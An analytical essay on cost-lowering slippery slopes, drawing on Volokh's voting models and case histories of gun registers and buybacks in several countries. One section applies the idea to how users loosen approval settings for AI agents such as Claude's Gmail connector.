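# Cost-Lowering Slopes: How a First Step Makes Further Steps Cheaper, in Policy and in AI Deployment

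## What a cost-lowering slope is

A cost-lowering slope is a sequence of two measures in which the first makes the second cheaper to carry out, and therefore more likely. The usual example is gun registration followed by confiscation. A government that wants to confiscate guns but does not know who owns them would have to search every home, rely on informers, or settle for the guns that owners hand in voluntarily. Searching every home would be expensive and would infuriate people who own no gun and might otherwise have backed a ban. Now suppose the government had set up a register some years earlier, perhaps to help solve crimes, and most owners had complied. The police would have a list of names and would need to visit only the registrants who kept their guns after the ban.

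Gun-rights groups were already using this argument as a warning in the 1990s. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the American law professor Eugene Volokh (*Harvard Law Review*, 2003), analyzes how it could be true. Volokh objects that the familiar images (the slope, the camel's nose, the thin end of the wedge) are only metaphors, which don't explain how a first step, A, could bring about a further step, B. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which adopting A, a measure you might like, makes it materially more likely, by whatever route, that other people will go on to adopt B, a measure you oppose. B may still be unlikely after A is adopted.

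That definition does not require A to imply B. Volokh accepts that a sensible person can tell the two apart, as with keeping a list of guns and taking them away, but he thinks this standard reply to slippery slope arguments settles very little. Someone deciding about A should ask whether the other people who will later vote, legislate or judge are likely to draw the line in the same place. He quotes a 1991 version of the reply from the journal *Ethics*, that if we can stop now, we will be able to stop later, and answers that there is "a different 'we' involved". A can lead to B even if it sways only a minority of those people, provided that minority holds the deciding votes.

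Volokh lists six routes by which registration might lead to confiscation. It might teach people to see gun ownership as a privilege that the state can withdraw. It might be one of a series of changes, each too small to bother opposing. It might give the gun-control movement momentum, or discourage people from buying guns and so shrink the bloc of voters who own them. The other two routes are cost-lowering, because the police would know from the register which homes to search and might gain legal grounds to search them. Volokh finds only these two fairly plausible in the case of guns. He also allows that registration could make confiscation less likely, for instance by prompting gun-rights groups to fight harder against later gun-control measures.

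### Cheaper to enact, or cheaper to make work

In a cost-lowering slope, A reduces the cost of making B work once B is law. Legislators who had thought B too expensive for what it would achieve then find it worth the expense. In a footnote, Volokh distinguishes this from the broader sense in which every slippery slope makes B easier to enact. Suppose a campaign wins the vote on registration (A), and its victory makes legislators more willing to listen to it next time. That makes confiscation (B) easier to pass, but no easier to enforce.

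So the mechanism needs no precedent and no change in anyone's moral views. It differs from the slope that Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* describes in general form, where accepting a reasonable-looking argument today makes a person more likely to accept a bad one later. A cost-lowering slope can work on people whose views stay the same, because they already wanted B, or would not have minded it, but were put off by its cost.

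Volokh credits the law professor Peter Swire with an earlier version of the idea. Swire observed in 1999 that once a government has paid for a database, further uses of it may be worth their cost when they would not have been before. The *shared machinery* is whatever A builds that B can reuse, such as records, equipment, trained staff or legal powers. The *incremental cost* of B is what B still costs once that machinery exists. Suppose B would cost 100 from scratch and A has already covered 80 of that, leaving an incremental cost of 20. If B is worth 30 to the people deciding, they would have rejected it before A but will adopt it afterwards. If it is worth 10, they will reject it either way. If it is worth 120, they would have adopted it even without A, so it would be a mistake to blame A for it.

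That last possibility makes it hard to prove that a slope exists. Confiscation has followed registration in England, New York City and Australia. Volokh thinks registration probably made confiscation easier, and so more likely, but he says plainly that one cannot be sure. He had wanted to illustrate the article with case studies but decided against it, because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or whether the second would have happened anyway. One can at least compare what B would have cost to run with A in place and without it. If the two figures are about the same, something other than lower costs led people from A to B.

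### What a first step can supply

Volokh closes his account with four questions for anyone weighing a proposal, each about a different thing that A might hand to those who want B:

- Information. A gun register supplies the names that a confiscation would need.
- Tools. Cameras on street lamps, which a city puts up to deter street crime, can later feed face-recognition software.
- Experience. A small school-voucher programme teaches officials which private schools to admit and how to supervise them, so a large programme becomes less of a gamble.
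- Legal power. A person's entry in a gun register may give a magistrate sufficient grounds to issue a warrant for that person's home.

The camera example is the one Volokh works out in numbers, to show how a proposal that would lose a vote at the outset can win once the cameras are up. It is also the simplest, because once the city has bought the equipment, it doesn't have to buy it again.

The effect of experience is less predictable. People often oppose a large reform that they like in principle because they expect the government to botch it, and that fear is a cost of the reform, just as spending is. A successful trial removes some of that fear, but a failed one may leave voters more sceptical of the large reform than they were before. Nobody knows in advance whether a trial will raise or lower the cost of the next step. Legal scholars who study path dependence (the way early choices constrain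 later ones) use the term "learning effects" for the favourable case, in which a step in one direction reduces the cost of another step in the same direction.

A *legal cost* is a legal obstacle that keeps a measure from working and that money does not remove. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids general searches, so even with an unlimited budget, American police could not lawfully search every house in a city for guns. Volokh thinks a register changes that, because it gives the police a specific reason to believe that a specific person has a gun, probably at home. He admits that some judges might disagree, especially if the entry were years old. The law can also block B directly, whether or not there is a register. When Volokh reissued the article in *Slippery Slope June* on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he noted that the Supreme Court had since held gun confiscation unconstitutional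 in *D.C. v. Heller* (2008), though by five votes to four and perhaps leaving room for bans on particular kinds of weapon.

### AI agents and what they may do

Volokh wrote about legislators, voters and judges, but the same reasoning about incremental cost applies to anyone who builds something for one purpose and could use it for another. Companies and individuals are now doing this with AI agents. An *AI agent* is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending email, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) define agents by their capacity for making decisions and taking action "with limited human supervision" in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The paper invites comment on, among other questions,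 how to hold an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will need to do.

*How tool use works*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that the model produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as the address and text of an email. Separate software then performs the operation and returns the result. The model's request is called a *tool call*. A *connector* is software that links an agent to an outside account or data source, such as a mailbox or a company's files, so that tool calls can reach it.

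Other software stands between the request and the action, so what an agent is able to do can differ from its *authority*, which is what it may do without asking. A model may be able to write a request to delete a folder but have no authority to delete anything, because the software will refuse the request. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, written instructions influence what the model attempts but don't change what the software allows.

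People adjust the software's authority through settings. A *permission rule* allows one kind of action, forbids it, or requires a person's approval first. The software requests that approval with an *approval prompt*, a message on which the person clicks yes or no. A *permission mode* sets how all actions are approved, for example by a person answering prompts or by an automated check that reviews actions in the person's place. The *default* is the setting that applies when nobody has chosen another. Many people never open the settings menu, so the default determines the software's authority in many cases.

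Claude's Gmail connector shows how these pieces fit together. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* announced a connection to Gmail that let Claude search a user's email. The connector gained the ability to send email in August 2026. Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* called the earlier lack of this feature a notable omission, and TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* collected reactions from users, one of whom feared that a mistaken reply to a client would expose confidential figures. The headlines slightly overstated the change. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude still asks for approval before sending each message by default. If the user switches to automatic mode, a check that "can miss risky actions" replaces the approval prompt.

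Letting an assistant send mail unasked takes less effort once it already reads the user's mail, because the account is linked. Some of the legal power, or its nearest equivalent in software, may be in place too. Google offers outside developers a permission to read Gmail without sending, but none to manage drafts without sending, so a user who lets an assistant write drafts in the mailbox has also given it Google's permission to send them. Only the maker's own settings then prevent it from doing so. The user has also gained experience with the assistant by reading its drafts. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* recommends starting with approval for every message and loosening the setting once the replies seem good enough. The last step is to change "Needs approval" to "Always allow" in a menu.

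That is about as low as an incremental cost can get. This doesn't show that reading led to sending, since Anthropic may have intended both from the start, and a setting that is easy to change has no effect until somebody changes it. The same menu also makes restriction easy. An organisation can let Claude search and summarise email but block it from sending, which Anthropic lists as a common use of the controls, and individual members cannot override them. A city that regrets its cameras has no similarly easy way to get its money back.

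A private mailbox also differs from the gun register in who makes the decisions. Volokh's definition concerns what *other people* will do after A, and he expressly sets aside the person who supports A and later comes round to B. An office fits this definition well enough if a security officer agrees to let the assistant read mail and the account's owner later allows staff to turn off the prompts. Someone with a private mailbox makes both choices alone, possibly months apart, and the second may not feel like a choice. Knowing how easy a setting is to change isn't enough to tell whether AI agents tend to gain authority through changes that nobody decides afresh, because that also depends on how people behave.

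A lower cost also doesn't make the further step a bad one. Volokh takes no side on whether cities should have cameras, with or without face recognition, and he points out that people who favour school vouchers for everyone would welcome a small programme that builds confidence in a large one. Opponents of B call this a slope, but people who want B will count its lower cost among the benefits of A. A user who wants to stop answering routine email has good reason to see the reading connector that way.

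## The theoretical argument and the conditions it needs

In Volokh's street-camera example, the same people vote twice, a few years apart. The first proposal is to put video cameras on street lamps. Twenty percent of the voters want no cameras. Another 20%, the moderates, want cameras as long as the police reuse the tapes every day and don't link the cameras to face-recognition software. The other 60%, the enthusiasts, also want face recognition and a permanent archive, but would accept plain cameras if that were all they could get. Plain cameras are the first step, A, and face recognition with archiving is the further step, B.

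Volokh then supposes that 30% of the moderates and 30% of the enthusiasts like the system in principle but think it costs too much. The moderates still willing to pay make up 14% of all voters, and the enthusiasts still willing to pay make up 42%. If someone proposes the whole package at the outset, it gets 42% and fails. Plain cameras get votes from both groups, for a total of 56%, and pass. Later someone proposes adding face recognition to the cameras the city now owns. Volokh assumes that this costs nothing extra, so the thrifty enthusiasts drop their objection and B passes with 60%.

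Nobody's opinion of surveillance changed between the two votes. The moderates who voted for cameras have the most to regret, because A would have had only 42% without them and they ended up with the outcome they like least.

### How many voters must object to the cost

Volokh calls his mix of opinions highly stylized, and he works out only the case in which 30% object to the cost. The thresholds below are calculated from his figures, but they replace that 30% with a variable share, k, and assume that a bare majority decides. They do not appear in his article.

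The whole package initially gets 60% × (1 − k) of the vote, where k is the share of camera supporters who object to paying for the cameras. This is more than half if k is under 1/6. Plain cameras get 80% × (1 − k), which is less than half if k is over 3/8. The slope therefore appears only when k is between about 17% and 37.5%. If k is 10%, the package passes at once with 54%, without a first step. If k is 40%, plain cameras get only 48%, so the second vote never takes place.

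Volokh assumes that the cost objection disappears once the cameras are up, but face recognition still needs software, storage and people to check the matches. B wins the second vote only if the cameras have reduced the share of enthusiasts who object to its cost to below the same 1/6. If that share falls from 30% to 15%, B gets 51% of the vote and passes. If it falls only to 20%, B gets 48% and fails, even though the cameras have made it much cheaper. Showing that A lowers the cost of B is therefore not enough to show that B will follow.

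A majority must also like B in principle. If only 45% of the city wanted face recognition, it would lose even if it were free. In Volokh's city, most people wanted more surveillance from the start and objected only to the price, so the enthusiasts could fairly describe the two votes as a way of giving the majority what it wanted.

Two of Volokh's simplifications affect how wide the range is. The first is that his example needs only a simple majority. Elsewhere in the article he assumes that a change in the law needs about 55% support, because it has to get through two legislative chambers and past an executive, and because people tend to favour the status quo. Under that rule the package passes at once only if k is 1/12 or less, and the cameras fail if k is over 5/16, or 31.25%, so his own figure of 30% is just inside the limit. He also assumes that the same share of people object to the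 cost of the plain cameras as to the cost of the whole package, though the package costs more. If 10% objected to the price of the cameras and 20% to the price of the package, the cameras would get 72% and the package 48%, and a slope would appear where the simpler calculation rules one out.

### One decider instead of an electorate

The arithmetic behind the thrifty enthusiasts' change of vote is simpler with a single decider, say a city council that acts as one person. Let F be the cost of the shared machinery, m the incremental cost of B, and b what B is worth to the council. The council adopts B after A, but would not have adopted it without A, when

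m < b < F + m.

Suppose the cameras, cables and recorders cost 10 million, the face-recognition software costs 1 million, and face recognition is worth 4 million to the council. Before the council has cameras, it would have to pay 11 million to get face recognition, so it refuses. Once the cameras are installed, it would pay only 1 million more, so it accepts.

The range between the two limits is always F wide. Cheaper software lowers both limits equally, whereas a first step that builds a lot of reusable equipment widens the range and so makes many later measures worth their cost. Only the part that B can reuse counts towards F. Suppose half of the cameras are too blurred for face recognition and the city would have to replace them. Then F is 5 million and m is 6 million, so the council will turn down face recognition worth 4 million even though it already has a camera on every corner.

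A council that compares 1 million with 4 million ignores the 10 million it has already spent, so it avoids the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of spending more on something because one has already spent a lot. Volokh's thrifty voters only sound as if they are making this mistake when they say that the city "might as well get the most bang for the buck". The council would be making it if it paid 1 million for software worth half a million so as not to waste the cameras. Some councils no doubt reason like that, and they would go further down the slope than the condition predicts.

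The argument requires that the city can't get its 10 million back. Volokh notes in a footnote that a proposal to abolish the whole system would also fail, because the thrifty enthusiasts, who once preferred no cameras, have no reason to now that the money is spent. If the city rented the cameras by the year, these voters would want to return them, and the dispute over F would recur at each renewal.

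A council that will also decide on B has no reason to worry about this, because the cameras only give it another option, which it can decline. The prospect of adding face recognition may even be a reason to buy the cameras. For example, the council would not pay 10 million for plain cameras that were worth 8 million to it, but it would pay 11 million for cameras and face recognition that were together worth 12 million.

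The danger arises when somebody else decides on B. For a person in that position, Volokh reduces the problem to how much they like A, how much they dislike B, and how likely A is to lead others to support B. A is worth supporting if its net benefit exceeds the harm of B times the *increase* in B's probability that A causes. Suppose a moderate thinks cameras would bring the city a net benefit of 3 million and face recognition would do 20 million of harm. If the cameras raise the chance of face recognition from 5% to 15%, the added expected harm is 2 million, and the moderate should still vote for them. If they raise it to 35%, the added expected harm is 6 million, and the moderate should vote against them. If face recognition will come either way, its harm is no reason to reject the cameras.

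The "somebody else" may be the decision-maker's own later self. Volokh leaves that case aside, but he quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's comparison with people who keep no cigarettes in the house while they try to quit smoking. The smoker worries about a later self who will briefly want something different, not one who wants the same things and has only learned more. The owner of a private mailbox who turns off an AI agent's approval prompts on a busy afternoon may be in a similar position.

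### Preferences with two peaks

Volokh treats the camera vote as one case of a general pattern. Political scientists often assume that people's preferences are *single-peaked*. If the options are in order, from no cameras through plain cameras to everything, each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. In Volokh's example of such an electorate, 30% want no cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want everything. The 40% in the middle can vote with those who want everything to bring in plain cameras, then vote with those who want no cameras to block anything further. As long as nobody's views change, they can vote for plain cameras with little risk of getting everything.

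The thrifty enthusiasts do not fit this assumption. They like having no cameras best, because it saves money, but if the city is going to have cameras they want to make full use of them. The option they like least is the one in the middle, where the city pays for the cameras and gets only part of the use. A graph of their preferences would have a peak at each end, so Volokh calls such preferences multi-peaked. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes as Multi-Peaked Preferences Slippery Slopes* he sorts the same voters by how they rank the three outcomes:

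| Ranking, best to worst | Share of voters | Vote for cameras? | Then for face recognition? | For everything at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, cameras, everything | 26% | No | No | No |
| None, everything, cameras | 18% | No | Yes | No |
| Cameras, none, everything | 14% | Yes | No | No |
| Everything, cameras, none | 42% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | | 56% | 60% | 42% |

The first row combines the 20% who oppose cameras on principle with the 6% who are moderates but find them too expensive. The second row contains the thrifty enthusiasts, who are only 18% of the city. Although they voted against the cameras, they decide the second vote. Volokh calls the middle position politically unstable because, once the city reaches it, there are enough votes to move to B.

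Other things besides cost can produce two peaks. Volokh describes people who would rather keep marijuana legal but who, once it is banned, want the police to enforce the ban strictly, because they think a law that people openly ignore is worse than a harsh one. He admits that he missed a slope of this kind in a 2001 newspaper article supporting cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers might hide their faces under floppy hats and large sunglasses, which would create pressure to fine the car's owner, whoever was driving. Volokh doesn't think that would be bad, but his article hadn't warned readers who might disagree.

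In the red-light case, the first step makes the further step more useful but no cheaper. In the notation above, it raises b and leaves F and m unchanged. The voting record could look the same as in the street-camera case, with A passing and then B, which had no chance at the outset. We could distinguish the two cases only by looking at the costs.

### Opposition at the threshold

Swire (1999), in *Financial Privacy and the Theory of High-Tech Government Surveillance*, presents the economies of scale in a government database as an argument *for* reusing its data. His example is tax returns, which other agencies could use to catch well-off people who fraudulently claim welfare benefits. No government would gather and organise the whole population's tax data just for that purpose, but the tax authority has already done so, and passing the data on costs little. In the notation above, the tax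 authority has already paid F, so catching the fraud only has to be worth m.

Swire writes that privacy advocates object to this process and call it "mission creep", a term he traces to the Vietnam War. Each new use may pass its own cost-benefit test, yet tax returns could end up more or less public. He notes that US federal law restricts other uses of tax returns because of this danger.

Swire also makes a political claim that has no counterpart in the camera vote. He argues that opposition to surveillance is strongest when the public faces a yes-or-no question about whether a system should exist at all. Australians defeated a national identity card in the 1980s, Germans in 1983 and 1987 resisted census questions they found intrusive, and a plan for a national medical identity card met significant opposition in the United States. Privacy advocates did much worse on less visible and more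 complicated questions, according to a report he cites on two decades of American legislation. Swire concludes that if a government already has fifteen uses for a category of data, it may be politically impossible to stop "the sixteenth or seventeenth uses", even if nobody would have approved them at the start.

If he is right, the political fight is part of the shared cost. Supporters of a database have to win one public argument about whether to build it, and later uses are then settled in technical debates that few people follow. This loosens a condition of the camera vote, where B needed a majority in principle because everyone voted on it. A further use that only 45% of the public would like might still be approved if most of the other 55% never heard about it.

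Swire's evidence for the claim is suggestive at best. His threshold cases are fights that became famous because the opposition was strong, and he doesn't count the databases that governments set up without much protest. The early questions he mentions were also simple and the later ones complicated, so his contrast doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of complexity. A complicated first step might go unnoticed, and a simple, alarming later use might cause an outcry. Swire says only that the political system *may* protect privacy relatively well at the threshold. He recommends judging a new flow of data by how its uses are likely to grow as well as by its immediate merits, and that advice holds up without the stronger claim.

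### Learning how to do it and learning to want it

A first step can leave behind knowledge as well as equipment or data, and here Volokh draws on research into path dependence. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* separates three strands of that research, from economics, biology and rational choice theory. The economic strand concerns increasing returns, where each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more attractive. Volokh regards the cost-lowering slope as analogous to this strand. The rational-choice strand concerns sequencing, where the outcome depends on the order in which people take up the options. Volokh compares sequencing with multi-peaked preferences.

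Learning effects belong to the first strand. In the passage Volokh quotes, Hathaway describes a step that "decreases the cost (or increases the benefit)" of the next one. Officials may learn how to carry out B, which lowers the cost m, or voters may learn that they like what B offers, which raises the benefit b.

Volokh's example of school vouchers illustrates learning how to run a programme. Suppose voters expect vouchers for every child to bring a benefit of 6 if the government runs the programme well and a harm of 10 if it runs it badly. If they think the two equally likely, the expected value is 3 − 5 = −2, and they vote no. Now the government runs a small programme, it goes well, and voters raise the chance of success to 80%. The expected value becomes 4.8 − 2 = 2.8, and they vote yes. If the small programme had failed, they would still have voted no.

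A trial is therefore a good bet for people who want B but don't have the votes for it. If it succeeds, they may win the next vote, and if it fails, they lose little unless their prospects would otherwise have improved. If B already has the votes, a trial can only put it at risk. Because a successful trial can win support for B, people who oppose vouchers on principle might vote against a small programme that they would quite like. In Volokh's account, these voters would rather the government didn't learn to be efficient at something they think it shouldn't do.

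Parameswaran, Sekeres and Goldblatt (2025) formally model the other kind of learning in *The Politics of the Slippery Slope*. Their summary for general readers, *The Slippery Slope*, describes voters deciding how much the government should spend on public goods. Poorer voters want more spending and richer ones want less. Many voters also underestimate what a public programme would do for them. When a moderate reform passes, these voters experience it and correct their estimate, and some then support a larger reform. The summary gives the example of people who got health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, and came to value it more.

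Some voters in the model anticipate this. Well-informed rich voters, who know that a moderate reform would win people over, may support a watered-down version so that people learn less from it. Voters who wrongly believe that the reform is worthless may push for an exaggerated version, hoping that it will disappoint everyone and be repealed. When enough voters think ahead in these ways, majorities can form and dissolve in a cycle, and no policy has a stable majority.

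The direction of this slope depends on the assumption that sceptical voters underestimate reforms. If people tended to overestimate reforms, experience would make them want less reform, and the first step would make the second less likely. The model shows that voters who learn from experience can produce a slope, but it doesn't show whether a particular public has underestimated a particular reform.

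It is also not quite a cost-lowering slope, because A changes people's opinion of B rather than its cost. In principle, we could tell the two apart by asking people before and after A whether they would support B if it cost nothing. In Volokh's camera example, 60% would say yes both times. In the model of Parameswaran and colleagues, more people would say yes after A. The difference matters to anyone trying to prevent B, because a weak first step may teach voters little about a reform's value, while a camera network that the police hardly use can run face recognition as well as a busy one.

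### Whether those who can stop now can stop later

The objection that we can stop later if we can stop now comes from an article by the legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg, and it assumes trust in a democracy's checks and balances. Volokh replies that the "we" who decide later may be different from the "we" who decide now, and the camera vote is an easy way to test this.

Before the city has cameras, 58% of voters would reject the whole package: 26% want nothing or can't justify the expense, 18% are thrifty enthusiasts, and 14% are moderates willing to pay. So "we" can stop B, face recognition, now. But the thrifty enthusiasts, nearly a third of the 58%, object only to the expense, and they change sides once the cameras are up. The coalition against B then shrinks to 40%, even though no new voters have arrived and no check or balance has failed.

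The deciding vote also passes from the moderates, who hold it on the cameras, to the thrifty enthusiasts, who hold it on face recognition. A moderate who reasons that "we" can always stop later is relying on those enthusiasts, who by then will have no reason to help block face recognition.

The objection does hold for the council that makes both decisions and keeps the same aims. It also holds for the single-peaked electorate, where the people in the middle decide both votes, and where something other than cost was keeping B out, such as a majority that dislikes face recognition whatever it costs. Volokh accepts much of this. He writes that slippery slopes would be unlikely in a world of fully rational voters with unlimited time and single-peaked preferences, and he thinks people who dismiss slippery slopes often assume such a world without noticing.

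The two writers disagree less than their exchange suggests. Van der Burg (2012) writes in *Slippery Slope Arguments* that such arguments are not fallacies but are seldom fully convincing, and that they matter most in institutions such as the law, where they may shift the burden of proof. That seems about right for cost-lowering arguments. A critic of the cameras who can point to reusable equipment, and to a sizeable group that likes face recognition but not its price, hasn't proved that face recognition will follow. But the people proposing the cameras should then explain to the moderates what will stop it.

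### A good first step refused

If the moderates take the warning seriously, they may vote against cameras they want. Volokh calls the result the *slippery slope inefficiency*. Even a measure that most people rightly consider beneficial can fail because enough of its natural supporters fear what comes next. In his example of gun registration, even many gun-rights enthusiasts might accept a register that helped solve some crimes if they were sure it would not lead to confiscation.

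The cameras passed with 56%, so it doesn't take many frightened people to defeat them. If the city requires 55%, they fail if slightly more than one in fourteen of the moderates who had supported them vote no. If it requires only a bare majority, they fail if six in fourteen do. In either case the city has no cameras, although 80% of its people like the idea and 56% were willing to pay for it.

Voters seldom know the figures needed to judge whether the fear is justified, and may not even know which further step somebody has in mind. They may reasonably suspect that the groups promoting A know more about it than they do. Volokh thinks it can therefore be rational for a busy person to oppose even mild proposals from a group known to want B, unless the proposal is clearly very good. He calls this crude rule the ad hominem heuristic and doesn't much like it, since it encourages people to attack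 each other's motives and leads voters to reject even more good first steps.

Refusing A is also risky, because a public that sees a modest measure blocked may become angry enough to demand the drastic one. And if the moderates expect cameras to lead to face recognition, they may vote against the cameras, so the city can lose them even if nobody was ever going to propose face recognition. Volokh therefore looks for ways to block B in advance, such as a constitutional right that forbids it or cameras that cannot work with the software, so that people who want only A can vote for it without fear of getting B.

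## Case histories: gun registers and identity numbers

A case history can show that a later step used systems set up for an earlier one. For example, police letters and auditors' reports may prove that the police used a register after a gun ban. But no document can prove that the ban would have failed without the register, which is why Volokh avoided case studies. Near the end of his article, he still asks other researchers to attempt them, and to include cases where a slope seemed likely but didn't occur.

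Part of the difficulty is that the same people may want both measures from the start. Pete Shields, who founded the group that became Handgun Control, Inc., told *The New Yorker* in 1976 that the plan was to slow the production and sale of handguns, then get them registered, and finally make nearly all private possession illegal. If a movement with that plan wins on registration and later on a ban, its popularity may explain both victories. (In the event, the United States adopted neither a national handgun register nor a national handgun ban.)

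Comparing places avoids some of this problem. If a country without a register bans the same guns and collects them at about the same cost as a country with one, the register can't have lowered the cost much.

### England and New York City

British police had records of legally held handguns long before anyone proposed to collect the guns. Since 1920 the law had required owners of pistols and rifles to hold a police certificate listing their guns. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Psychological Evaluation and Gun Control* (1996) describes the system just before the 1997 handgun ban, when pistols, revolvers and rifles required a firearm certificate, most shotguns required a separate certificate, and air guns required none. In March 1996 a man shot dead sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland. Parliament banned the larger handguns early in 1997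 and extended the ban to .22 pistols later that year.

Owners in England, Wales and Scotland handed in 162,198 handguns, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament. It is harder to say how many of these the police already knew about, because, as a minister acknowledged that December, nobody had kept a central count of which surrendered guns had been legal. *Australia* (Reuter and Mouzos, 2003), a study mainly of the Australian buyback, gives figures that allow a rough check. The number of guns on firearm certificates fell from 414,000 to 305,000 in the year after 1996, a drop of 109,000, and owners handed in about 110,000 large-calibre handguns under the first of the two bans. Most of those handguns therefore probably came from certificate holders, although owners may have disposed of other guns in the same year.

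The government couldn't budget reliably from the certificates. The Independent reported in 1997 that the expected compensation had risen from £24 million to at least £150 million, partly because the first estimate had left out accessories and ammunition. Reuter and Mouzos put the eventual total at about £90 million. Running the scheme was fairly cheap. By June 1999, according to Hansard, administration had cost £4.6 million and police forces had received another £3.8 million, a total of about £52 per handgun.

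The documentation for New York City is much thinner. The city began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967 and banned many semi-automatic ones in 1991. The police then wrote to registered owners, who had to surrender the banned guns, disable them or take them out of the city. This is the clearest use of a register in any of these cases, since the police knew whom to write to only because those owners had obeyed the earlier law. For this case Volokh relies on Olson and Kopel (1999), two American opponents of gun control writing mainly about England. They treat registration as one of several causes of the British ban, along with a fall in the number of gun owners that left the remaining owners politically weak.

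### When an entry in a register justifies a search

New York is also the only one of Volokh's three examples to which the Fourth Amendment applies, so it is the only one where his legal-cost argument could work as he describes it. An American magistrate may issue a search warrant only on *probable cause*, a reasonable ground for believing that the police will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. While a gun is legal, its entry in the register is not evidence of any crime. Once the legislature bans the gun, the same entry suggests that the person named in it is committing an offence. The register and the ban together therefore give the police the power to search, because with the ban alone they would have neither the names nor the grounds.

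The entry still doesn't prove that the owner has kept the gun or keeps it at home. Volokh cites a 1975 federal appeals decision that a report's age matters less when the object is not something people use up. He also cites several appeals courts that allowed searches of suspects' homes because people usually keep guns there. Two other courts refused, one because a murderer was unlikely to store the murder weapon at home, and the other in a case about dynamite. An owner who means to defy a ban may be as careful as the murderer, but Volokh replies that a gun is most useful within reach.

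Volokh is arguing by analogy, since the decisions concern suspects in criminal investigations, and he cites no court that has issued a warrant on a register entry alone. The argument also matters only for owners who refuse to comply. The governments in the cases below mostly paid people to hand in their guns and threatened to prosecute those who didn't, and a police force that expects to search few homes saves little by gaining the right to search them.

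### Australia, with and without registers

Australia comes closest to a controlled comparison, because its states adopted the same ban at the same time and only some had registers. On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later the federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns, to buy them back at market value, and to register all firearms. *The main reforms*, a chapter by Simon Chapman, a gun-control campaigner who took part in the debate, lists Victoria, South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory as already registering rifles and shotguns. New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania did not.

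Chapman also gives the number of guns that each state collected. Those figures work out to one gun for every 18.6 adults in the five places with registers, and one for every 23 in the three without. New South Wales accounts for the difference. The other two places without registers, Queensland and Tasmania, together collected one gun for every 17 adults, slightly better than the places with registers. According to Chapman, many people blamed the poor result in New South Wales on owners who reasoned that the authorities didn't know about their guns. That may be so, but owners in Queensland and Tasmania could have reasoned the same way.

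Guns per adult is a crude measure, since people in farming areas own more guns. The share of banned guns that owners surrendered would be a better measure, but only a place with a register can calculate it with any confidence. Victoria had 220,000 registered guns in the banned categories. It collected about 210,000 guns, but a fifth of those had never been registered. Reuter and Mouzos put the surrender rate for registered guns at about 70%, though their rounded figures give about 76%. Some of the registered guns that weren't surrendered may have belonged to farmers who were legally allowed to keep them. Tasmania had no register, and its police estimated that they had collected 90% of the banned guns. A gun-control group thought the share in New South Wales and Queensland might be only 50%. Reuter and Mouzos give a national range of 40% to 80%.

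The lack of registers made planning harder. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) reports that officials added up the states' guesses and got about 1.5 million relevant guns. Owners handed in about 640,000. The government raised about A$500 million through a tax. It spent about A$304 million on compensating owners and A$57 million on the states' costs, with dealers' claims for lost business still to come. The auditors complained that without a credible target nobody could say how well the scheme had worked.

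Registers also helped to find guns after the deadline when their owners had ignored both the law and the offer of payment. Volokh cites a newspaper report from Canberra that 174 registered guns were still missing when the buyback ended, and that the registry had begun tracking them down and confiscating them without compensation. The Australian Capital Territory had collected about 5,400 guns by then, so the missing ones were the last few per cent.

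A register was no help with guns that had never been on it. The Australian Border Force's *National Firearms Amnesty 2017 Report* describes a three-month amnesty that year for people who still had unregistered guns. Governments also promised a linked national register in 1996, but The Australia Institute's *Australian gun control* (2025) lists it among the resolutions they had still not carried out.

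### New Zealand and Canada

New Zealand had no record of who owned most of the guns it banned and collected. Gun owners needed a licence, but the police recorded individual guns only in certain classes. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, and on 11 April Parliament banned most semi-automatic firearms. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) found that the only banned guns on record were those held under an "E endorsement", a special licence for military-style semi-automatics. The police had recorded between 13,175 and 15,037 of these, depending on the date of the count.

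By February 2020 the police had accounted for 95% of the recorded guns. Owners had handed in 10,009 of them, and another 4,211 were awaiting a decision, for example on whether to compensate a dealer or let an owner keep the gun for pest control. The police had telephoned the licence holders, although some owners said that officers had asked for guns that had already been handed in.

The scheme as a whole collected or modified 61,332 guns, about 50,000 of them from people whose guns were not on any police list. Estimates of the original number of guns ran from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the scheme may have accounted for anywhere from about a quarter of them to all of them. Economists who reviewed the estimates for the police concluded that nobody could place much confidence in them. With a register, the police could at least have worked out what share the scheme had reached.

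Compensation was on track to reach about NZ$120 million. Administration cost up to NZ$35 million, or NZ$570 per gun, against a planned NZ$18 million. The Auditor-General attributes the overrun to a hasty estimate that the police scaled from Australian costs before they knew what the software would cost. By the end of 2019 computing was the largest item, and some of that money paid for a system in which owners entered the details of their guns, so the police were in effect building part of the missing list. Parliament created a full register in 2020, and it opened in 2023, so in this case the register came after the confiscation.

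From the late 1990s, Canada required owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns. The scheme cost far more than first estimated. According to a press statement by critics of registration, published by Scoop, it was meant to cost a few million dollars but cost close to C$2 billion. In 2012 Parliament ended the scheme and ordered the records destroyed. In 2020, about two weeks after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, the government banned a long list of semi-automatic guns. By June 2026 it had outlawed about 2,500 types, including the AR-15 and the Ruger Mini-14, according to Bronskill (2026) in *CP NewsAlert*.

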